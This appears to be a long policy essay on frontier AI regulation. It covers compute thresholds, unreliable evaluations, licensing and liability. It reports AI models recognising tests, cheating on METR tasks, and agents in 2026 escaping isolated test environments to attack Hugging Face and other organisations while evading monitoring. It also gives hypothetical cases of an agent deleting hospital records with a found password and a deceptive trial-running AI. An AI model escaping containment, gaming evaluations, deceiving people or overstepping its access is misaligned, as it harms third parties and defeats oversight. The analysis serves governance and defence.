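Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how OpenAI divided compute between pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which refines it. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance, though Epoch AI stresses that this figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

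Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations of pre-training and 1 percent as many, 10²⁴, of post-training. The total, 1.01 × 10²⁶, is just above California's threshold. A developer using the newer methods might match that model with 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The total would then be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's.

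Regulators can close some of these gaps by changing what companies must count. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its compute. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), developers of distilled models must include the compute used to train the original. It is less clear what they should count when a large model only wrote some of the smaller one's training text. Epoch AI uses this case to show how hard training compute is to define.

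### Raising or lowering the threshold

Regulators also haven't agreed whether caution means raising or lowering the compute threshold. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models should rise as companies train with more compute. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its threshold in line with "the state of the art", and California's annual review has a similar aim. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might need another law.

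Political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ operations within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable but exempt models that may be more capable than those the original threshold was written to catch.

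### Test scores that depend on the tester

A test of what a model can do measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, but the result can depend heavily on the test setup. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9 percent with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model.

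The foundation treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparing models. A safety regulator would care more about the higher one, because users can build better harnesses too. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the tester didn't find the right way to bring the ability out, and the result then makes the model look safer than it is.

A percentage score also can't be used to calculate a safety factor. Astra's higher score is only 1.6 times its lower one, but its shortfall from 100 percent shrank from 37.3 points to 0.1, a factor of 373. Someone who wanted a twofold margin would have to decide whether to apply it to the score or to the shortfall.

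Hours are a better unit, since two hours is twice as long as one. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. These figures differ by a factor of about 24, three times the largest safety factor in Iowa's boiler rule, and METR did not consider them robust.

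Steel also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that AI systems can sometimes recognize a test, and report that experts expect more powerful systems to do so more reliably. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. The evidence doesn't show how often this happens or how much it changes test results, so a regulator can't correct for it with a fixed margin.

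Wasil and colleagues suggest checking whether developers can predict how a model will behave in new situations. They also propose giving testers a set of models that behave identically in the test, though some have been trained to disregard instructions when nobody is watching. The testers would have to identify those models by examining the internal workings of the whole set. If they could do this reliably, regulators would have more reason to trust that models behave in use as they do in tests. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from such methods that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

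### Anthropic's intervals between evaluations

Anthropic tried to build a safety margin into its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were supposed to give Anthropic enough warning to strengthen safeguards before a model became dangerous.

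This resembles a boiler inspection schedule, but the equivalent of the corrosion rate is the rate of efficiency improvement, which the inspector would have to estimate from the same uncertain studies. If physical compute stays the same, effective compute quadruples in about 15 months when efficiency triples each year, and in about four months when it improves 60-fold each year. The three-month limit was useful because Anthropic needed only the date to apply it.

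Anthropic extended the limit to six months in October 2024, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Longer intervals can produce better tests, but they also leave more time for a model to improve between tests. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one based on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A boilermaker in a state that had adopted the ASME code could not have dropped its safety factor this way.

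### Why AI may have no counterpart to tensile strength

Better tests might not solve the problem, because it isn't clear what they should measure. A boiler bursts when steam pressure exceeds its strength. But California's law lists three very different ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's or user's control. A model could be dangerous in one of these ways and far from dangerous in another, so each would need its own measure of strength and load.

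An engineer can calculate how a new boiler will behave from the properties of steel, but a developer has to observe a trained model to learn what it does. Touzet and colleagues warn that a model's good behavior in a laboratory gives little certainty about its behavior with real users or other AI systems.

People who misuse AI also adapt. One could measure a safeguard's strength by the hours an expert needs to defeat it, and divide this by the hours an attacker is likely to spend. But the first person who succeeds can publish the method, and everyone else can then repeat it in minutes, whereas bursting one boiler doesn't make the next easier to burst.

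A model can also change after the test. In Epoch AI's illustration of the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training raised a model with $20 million of pre-training to a level that had previously required $200 million of pre-training. A company could test a model, find that it would take ten times the compute to reach a dangerous level, and lose that margin years later if someone discovers a better training method.

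Regulators can require a developer to repeat its tests after changing a model, but they have little control over people who download a model and modify it themselves. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, partly through models that run on a personal computer. In that case, a safety margin that depends on a company's safeguards lasts only until people can get the same abilities elsewhere.

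### What regular trends can and cannot replace

Defenders of cautious numerical rules can reply that individual benchmark scores are noisy but combined scores are fairly predictable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. A regulator could use such a trend to decide when to repeat tests, without knowing exactly what the next model will be able to do.

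That works only while the trend lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. A margin set to last a year at the old rate would have run out in a little over six months. The index also averages many abilities, so it could rise steadily while the one ability that matters for weapons or cyberattacks jumps.

### Limiting what surrounds the model

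Regulators can measure and limit a model's surroundings even when they can't measure the model. Suppose a company runs 20 copies of an AI agent, a system that acts through software, and gives each copy a payment card that the bank blocks after $500 of spending. The agents can't spend more than $10,000 through those cards, however capable they are. Like a boiler's safety valve, the limit works without anyone knowing exactly how strong the rest of the system is.

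Whether such limits bound the harm depends on how the harm would occur.

| Limit | What an inspector can check | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Payment records and card limits | Money the agents can pay out | Harm from what they buy, or that costs nothing |
| Permissions | Access settings | Changes to files and accounts they cannot reach | Misuse of the access they have |
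| Network access | Connections and traffic records | Contact with outside computers, while the barrier holds | Information that people carry out |
| Number of copies | The company's computers and their workload | Work done per hour on those computers | Copies running elsewhere |

By contrast, the NRC's proposed limit of ten metric tons of nuclear fuel material for very small reactors also limits the harm from an accident, which can't release more radioactive material than the reactor contains. AI has no comparable inventory. Dangerous instructions may take only a page of text, and an agent with permission to manage a hospital's records could delete them without spending any money.

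The limits also have to hold against the model. A software barrier may have flaws, and a more capable model is more likely to find them, so the barrier's strength depends on the model's ability, which nobody can measure well. AI agents escaped from supposedly isolated test environments in 2026. A computer with no network connection is harder to escape from than one behind a firewall, and a spending limit that a bank enforces is safer than telling the model not to overspend.

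These limits are therefore most useful for an agent that does a defined job inside one company, where an inspector can list what the agent can reach and estimate the worst loss. They are much less useful for a chatbot that gives advice to millions of people, because the harmful act happens outside the company's systems. The developer can't enforce them on a model that anyone can download.

### Banks as a closer parallel than steel

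Unlike steel, banks change their behavior in response to the rules written about them. When German banks' capital requirements came to depend on their own risk estimates, those estimates became too low. Koessler and colleagues expect AI developers to have the same incentive to underestimate risk if regulators base decisions on developers' estimates. If regulators used a compute threshold instead, a developer could stop training just below it, much as banks offered 364-day credit lines to stay under Basel I's one-year limit.

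Training compute can also fail as a proxy for ability without anyone trying to evade the rule. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to competition and the difficulty of scaling up new methods. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to get more ability from less compute, regardless of what legislators had chosen to measure.

Bank supervisors responded to such problems by using several imperfect measures together. The output floor, for example, limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The AI Act combines measures too, since the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. Bertuzzi reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support a rebuttal mechanism, which would let developers contest the classification of a model above the threshold. That would spare some harmless models, but the evidence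 would probably come from developers' own evaluations, and when those miss an ability, the error tends to favor the developer. A floor of basic duties that no test result could remove would limit the damage from such errors.

The 1996 rule for banks' trading models suggests another way to set a margin. Supervisors raised a bank's multiplier when its losses exceeded its estimates too often. AI regulators could count how often a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability that people find after release, and require earlier or more frequent tests from developers with many misses. This would produce evidence much faster than waiting for catastrophes. Outside researchers would need to do the searching, because otherwise a developer that searched less would have a better record.

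The parallel with banks is also limited, because a bank's capital and losses are both measured in dollars, and a bank can't lose more on its loans than it has lent. Nobody can put a similar ceiling on the harm from a general-purpose AI system, so even a regulator who corrected every biased test would not know how large a buffer to require.

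## What an AI license could require without a risk estimate

An agency can license an AI developer without knowing how large a safety margin its systems need. Regulators of older technologies required things that an official could check, such as a backup cooling pump or a banker's clean record. An agency could set similar requirements for much of what an AI developer does.

### Approving the model or supervising the company

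*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for governments to act before the most capable general-purpose models cause harm. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a widely available model, and the abilities can spread quickly to other models. It proposes safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could include licensing the release of models, and possibly their development.

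The paper presents licensing as one option and warns against overregulation. Its proposed standards begin with risk assessments based on tests for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine whether and how a company may release a model. Such a license would depend on evaluations that are still unreliable.

Drug approval also depends on test results, but drug tests are more informative than AI tests. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none has a serious reaction, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that such reactions affect no more than about one patient in 1,000. Under a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, AI developers could not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in federal testing for loss of control and other dangers, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier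 AI*. But 3,000 harmless test sessions are little evidence of what would happen if a user spent weeks looking for a way to misuse the model.

A regulator could instead supervise the company, as bank examiners do. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act combines the two approaches. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities before release. Officials could collect the certificates without evaluating any AI system, but they would need a very good evaluation to judge the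 safety demonstrations.

### A sample license

Suppose a developer called Alder spends $2 billion a year on AI research. It plans to train an agent that writes and runs software, use the agent inside the company, and then sell it.

Alder's sample license, below, relies mainly on supervising the company. The thresholds that decide who needs it come from a framework Anthropic published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or whose AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The sample license uses only the two financial thresholds, which an accountant can check.

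In the last column, a "rough" evaluation can show that the agent has an ability or is more capable than an earlier model. A "precise" one would let officials calculate how likely or how large a harm is.

| Clause | Borrowed from | What officials check | AI evaluation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers need a license | Bank charters | Revenue and research spending | None |
| Separate permits for training, internal use and release | Reactor permits | Whether Alder has met the conditions for each stage | None for training, rough for the later stages |
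| Worst credible accident | Reactor siting | What escaped agents could reach, and for how long | None if reviewers assume very capable agents, otherwise rough |
| Independent layers of protection | Reactors and aircraft | Diagrams, access settings, shutdown drills | None for the design, rough for its strength |
| Required development process | Aviation software | Records that link each safety requirement to a control and a test | None |
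| Management test | Banks | Executives' records and competence | None |
| Resident inspectors | Nuclear plants | Daily work, logs and repairs | None |
| Incident reports | Aviation | Whether reports are complete and on time | None |
| Limit on the probability of catastrophe | Aircraft systems | A calculated probability | Precise |

Alder's license leaves out the last clause, because nobody could check the calculation.

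**Training.** An AI model with access to software tools during training can do harm before it is finished, unlike a reactor without fuel. Alder must therefore have its protections in place before training begins. The agency doesn't have to predict what the model will be able to do. Alder bears the risk that it will never get the later permits.

**The worst credible accident.** Alder must assume that 1,000 copies of the agent leave the test network together and can use every password stored there. It works out which accounts, computers and money they could reach, and how long they would have. If each copy takes ten actions a minute and the staff need eight hours to notice and stop them, the copies can take 4.8 million actions. An automatic cutoff after five minutes would reduce that to 50,000. Inspectors can time the cutoff in a drill, as engineers measured how fast a containment building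 leaked. Limiting the number of actions doesn't limit the harm, though, because a single action can publish a dangerous file.

Reviewers can do this analysis without testing the agent, just as the Commission assumed a melted core without estimating how likely it was. But if they assume the agent can defeat any software barrier, only a disconnected computer will pass. To approve anything else, they need a rough evaluation of which barriers hold. Alder could have its strongest existing agents and a team of human experts attack each barrier, and the agency would give no credit for any barrier that the agents or the experts broke. A barrier that survives might still fail against the next model.

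**Layers of protection.** A reviewer removes one layer at a time from Alder's diagram and checks that the others would still contain the agents. Two layers count as one if one stolen password opens both, if one employee can turn off both, or if both rely on the same AI model. Alder could meet this requirement more easily by giving outsiders some of the controls, such as letting the data center's owner cut the power and the bank enforce a spending limit.

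The license might require that agents under test can't contact outside computers. Alder records which control enforces this, and someone from another team checks that control before each test and after each change. These checks cover the software around the model but not the model itself, because nobody can trace a safety requirement to particular weights. The license also names the executives responsible for containment and security. Two resident inspectors can read the logs and stop a test until Alder corrects a fault. The agency rotates these inspectors, as the NRC does with its own.

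**Internal use and release.** Alder must repeat the drills with the finished model before its own staff use the agent. Before selling the agent, Alder needs a rough evaluation of what it can do that earlier agents couldn't. If it has important new abilities, the first permit covers a small group of customers, and Alder can expand after a period without serious incidents. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations, like the slow change that made earlier airplanes a useful guide to new ones. Letting people download the model would require a separate permit, because Alder could never take back the copies.

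The license is weakest at the release stage because inspectors can learn a lot about Alder's computers and managers, but far less about what millions of customers will do with the agent.

### The test escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

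The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI said in August that it found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of the organizations targeted in that summer's incidents never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during a training run, and the company stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India.

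At least three protections failed in the Hugging Face case. The agents reached outside systems, they communicated with one another, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't identify them in time to stop the attack. Public accounts don't establish that these failures had a single cause. But unlike a burst pipe, the agents put pressure on every barrier at once. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat companies' security protocols.

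The number of agents that joined is another reason not to count one agent as an independent check on another. If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, each with a 1 percent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined.

Anthropic's cases suggest another shared cause of failure. A tester may rely on both a network barrier and the model's training not to attack real systems. But a model told to attack a practice target may treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise, so an error in setting up the network could defeat both protections.

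These cases show that a license shouldn't treat testing as a safe stage, and that separate controls need separate operators. They don't show how often containment fails. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents, but we don't know how many tests stayed contained. The cases are also weak evidence about catastrophes, because the incidents developers had disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts.

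### Disclosure, audits and licenses in late 2026

The laws in the table below don't require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Only Jayapal's outline would create a true license.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Demands on large developers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Enforceable duties without prior approval |
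| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Disclosure |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No duty to have an audit | Regulation of auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Disclosure |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary commitment |
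| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Publish plans, report incidents, accept outside review | Disclosure and audit, with a power to suspend |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline for a bill | Obtain a charter, and approval for high-risk systems | License |

Of the rules in force, the EU's come closest to a license. A developer must notify the European Commission when its model crosses the compute threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can later require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer must also evaluate the model, which takes at least a rough test, and it usually runs that test itself.

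Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The act would license outside reviewers rather than developers. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

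California also regulates auditors in more detail than it regulates the decision to release a model. The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates a voluntary state credential for organizations that assess AI risks, but expressly doesn't require anyone to hire one in order to develop or deploy AI. AB 1405 goes further by allowing only registered auditors to check compliance with state AI laws from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work.

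Under SB 813, the company being assessed may pay the assessor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. That rule may not be enough to keep assessors independent. Steamboat owners in 1838 paid a fixed fee for each inspection, but inspectors still had a reason to please them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

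The White House accord, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, has the same weakness. It describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. All but the auditor are part of the company, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the outside audits have no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. PYMNTS adds that the accord has no penalties and that companies needn't publish the audits. Commercial pressure to release a model could therefore weaken every layer at once.

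Under a June 2026 executive order, the federal government also asks for about a month of access to models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this review as voluntary.

Some developers have promised to do parts of what the sample license would require. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. These evaluators would resemble resident inspectors, but the company could end the arrangement unless a law required it. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would review a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for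 a particular use, before releasing models that reach certain danger thresholds. A safety case lets outsiders see which assumptions a company relies on, but each assumption still needs good evidence, and if the safety case is voluntary, the company judges its own argument.

California's next law could come closer to Alder's license. In November 2026 a state report, prepared with four outside experts, recommended mandatory state standards and independent verification during training, development and deployment. CalMatters lists further proposals:

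- Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which the state could limit.
- The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

An official could check most of these requirements without an AI evaluation. In the Hugging Face case, faster detection would have helped more than a shorter reporting deadline, because OpenAI couldn't report its agents' role until it knew about it. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the governor had also asked the experts to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies and redefining critical incidents to include loss of control.

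These recommendations need legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that the form of federal AI legislation is still unclear and that states may move faster.

### Entrenched incumbents

Critics of licensing worry that it would protect large companies from competition. If complying with the license cost $20 million a year, it would take 1 percent of Alder's research budget but 40 percent of a startup's $50 million budget. A spending trigger would exempt the startup until its budget reached $1 billion, when the same cost would be 2 percent. But as algorithms improve, a small, exempt company may build a dangerous model cheaply, so the agency would also need the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

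The history of bank charters suggests a risk in having legislators approve each AI license. American states once chartered each bank by a separate act of the legislature, which favored founders with political connections. From the late 1830s, "free banking" laws let anyone who met published conditions open a bank, and Congress took the same approach in 1863. Jayapal's plan to have Congress approve each large AI company would return to the earlier method.

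Established companies can also gain by writing the rules. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The boiler code shows that industry can help write useful rules, but the code's advisers included boiler users and an insurer, whom weak rules would have hurt.

### Rules written too early

Early rules can also preserve early mistakes. Many of the design criteria written for water-cooled reactors didn't fit other types. AI designs are changing faster than reactor designs did. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let a new definition of an advanced system take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

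A standing committee revised the boiler code. The transparency and audit requirements in a June 2026 draft of federal AI legislation would instead lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An expiry date removes bad rules, but it also removes good ones if Congress is slow to renew them. Legislators could put inspection rights and reporting duties in the law, because these don't depend on how models work, and let an agency revise the financial thresholds and technical standards.

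### Regulators without expertise

The agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Enforcing most of the sample license would require accountants, investigators and computer security specialists rather than AI researchers, and fees could pay for them. Judging the worst credible accident is harder, and a weak agency might accept whatever the developer considered credible.

Several current proposals would rely on outside auditors for this expertise. The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator knows too little to supervise the people who do checks on its behalf. An AI agency could use outside auditors more safely if it chose them itself and employed enough experts to question their work. The June draft would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, which could pay for some of those experts.

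### Refusals without proof of danger

Under the sample license, the agency would refuse a developer that failed a condition, even if nobody had shown that its model was dangerous. If Alder's cutoff took 40 minutes in a drill instead of five, the agency could refuse the license for that reason, without predicting a catastrophe.

The five-minute limit is arbitrary, as Alder might point out, but so were the thyroid dose limit for reactor sites and, in part, the boiler code's safety factor. Such a number is easier to defend if the agency explains it, applies it to everyone and revises it when new evidence appears. The nuclear record also suggests that agencies find it hard to refuse applications at all. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction of the breeder reactor near Detroit despite its own committee's warning.

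The objection is much stronger when a developer has met every condition and officials still want to halt its model, because they then need evidence about the model itself. Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Proving this before any harm occurs would take something close to a risk estimate.

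California's proposal would require "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before officials could order a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Those limits would reduce the harm from a mistaken order, which matters when officials must act on rough evidence.

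## Which liability rules for AI work without a risk estimate

An agency can refuse Alder a license before any harm occurs, but a court can hold it liable only afterward. Suppose a billing company rents Alder's agent to clean up its databases. The agent finds a hospital's password on the billing company's computers, logs in and deletes patient records to free up storage. The hospital, which has no contract with Alder, closes its emergency room for two days and loses $30 million. A patient whose ambulance has to drive farther suffers a permanent injury.

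The table compares four rules under which the hospital might sue. Under each of them, it must also prove how much it lost.

| Rule | What the court must judge about the risk | What the hospital must prove | What Alder has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | How likely and how large the harm was, compared with the cost of preventing it | Carelessness, and that proper care would have prevented the damage | Follow accepted practice |
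| Breach of a fixed statutory duty | Nothing | The breach, and that compliance would have prevented the damage | Comply, but no more |
| Strict liability | Nothing | That the agent caused the damage | Prevent harm when that costs less than paying for it |
| Strict liability with compulsory cover and a cap | Nothing | That the agent caused the damage | The same, up to the cap, if premiums reflect its care |

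### Negligence and the missing probability

Suppose Alder could have prevented the damage by having a person approve every large deletion, at a cost of $2 million a year. If this were the only harm to consider, Alder would be careless under Learned Hand's formula only if the yearly chance of the $30 million loss was above one in 15. The hospital's expert puts that chance at 10 percent and Alder's puts it at 1 percent. While evaluations remain unreliable, the court has no good way to choose between the two estimates. The accident is only weak evidence of how likely the loss was, because developers whose agents did no harm never appear in court.

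Courts can often avoid this calculation by looking at industry standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards can therefore already carry legal weight. For example, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that developers plan how to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable. If Alder had no such plan, the hospital could present that as evidence of carelessness.

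A court can check for a plan without estimating any risk. Kierans and colleagues also conclude that many AI companies already appear to be in breach of their duty. That is less certain, because the guidance lets companies apply it as suits their needs, and a court could find the way they applied it reasonable. The hospital would also have to show that a plan would have stopped this agent in time.

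In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law has a second weakness. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI. They would ask whether Alder ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released an agent that nobody fully understood.

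### A duty with a number in it

Suppose a law requires Alder to be able to stop its agents within five minutes of an alarm, as the sample license did, and this time it took 40 minutes, according to its logs. To decide whether Alder complied, the court only has to compare the two times.

The hospital still has to prove that the delay caused the harm. At ten actions a minute, the agent could take 50 actions before a timely cutoff and 400 before the late one. If it deleted the records with its third command, a timely cutoff wouldn't have saved them, and the hospital would lose its case. Alder also has little reason to correct a danger that the law doesn't cover.

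### Strict liability moves the estimate to the developer

American law already imposes strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts and legislatures to treat the most advanced AI systems the same way. The hospital would then win by showing that Alder's agent caused the damage, even if Alder had taken every known precaution.

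This spares the court from deciding what counts as reasonable care, but Alder still has to decide for itself. It gains from the $2 million approval step only if the yearly chance of the $30 million loss is above one in 15, the same threshold that the court needed under negligence. Alder knows its agent better than a judge does and pays for its own mistakes, but it may still badly misjudge that chance. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks, an effect known as the winner's curse.

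Strict liability also gives Alder a reason to invent new precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this the main advantage of strict liability over negligence, which requires only well-established precautions. The advantage is larger for AI than for boilers, because AI developers don't yet know how to make very capable systems safe.

Causation remains hard to prove. An employee of the billing company, an intruder or another company's agent might have deleted the records, and most of the evidence is in Alder's logs. Kierans and colleagues point to medicine, where injured patients struggle to show whether a doctor or an AI system made the mistake, even when the doctor was supervising the system. Legislators can help by requiring Alder to keep logs and hand them over, and by letting the court presume the missing facts if Alder doesn't.

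### Losses larger than the company

Suppose Alder is worth $5 billion, and a flaw in its agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of disabling 2,000 hospitals at once. At $30 million per hospital, the loss would be $60 billion, or an average of $60 million a year. But Alder can't lose more than $5 billion, so its average loss is at most $5 million a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $10 million a year on removing the flaw, even though doing so would prevent six times that amount in average losses to society. Negligence, a statutory duty and strict liability all have this problem.

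Compulsory insurance can reduce it. If Alder had to carry $20 billion of cover, a fair premium for this risk would be $20 million a year, and the $10 million precaution would pay for itself. But the insurer would have to recognize that the precaution works and lower the premium. If it charged every developer the same amount, the precaution would save Alder nothing on its premium. Alder would also have difficulty finding the cover, since $20 billion is 40 times what nuclear insurers provide for a reactor site.

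### Setting the amount by a simple rule

Legislators can set a minimum level of cover without estimating the worst case. An AI law could copy the 1957 rule for reactors and require as much cover as private insurers would sell, or it could require a fixed share of a developer's research spending. At 25 percent, Alder would need $500 million of cover, a figure an accountant could verify. The law could also let Alder meet the requirement by holding more of its own capital. Its owners would then have more to lose, which would give them a reason to be careful even if no insurer could judge how safe the agent was.

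An arbitrary amount still helps with compensation, since $500 million would pay for 16 accidents like the one at the hospital, but it does much less for prevention. If the flaw disabled 2,000 hospitals, Alder and its insurer would together lose $5.5 billion, so the precaution would be worth $5.5 million a year to them, which is still less than it costs.

Research spending is also a poor proxy for danger. A startup that spends $50 million would need only $12.5 million of cover, even if its model were as dangerous as Alder's. A much higher minimum would increase that startup's cover but exclude other startups whose products are harmless.

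Weil would instead make the required insurance grow with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or investors to supply enough capital. This requirement would match the danger more closely than a flat minimum, but Weil acknowledges that regulators would have to estimate the largest harm each system is likely to cause, which would probably take better evaluations. For now, a flat minimum is more practical, and regulators could raise it for a model when even a rough test finds a dangerous ability.

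### Weil's damages for near misses

Insurance can't cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurers or stop the courts from working. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it, by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives another $20 million.

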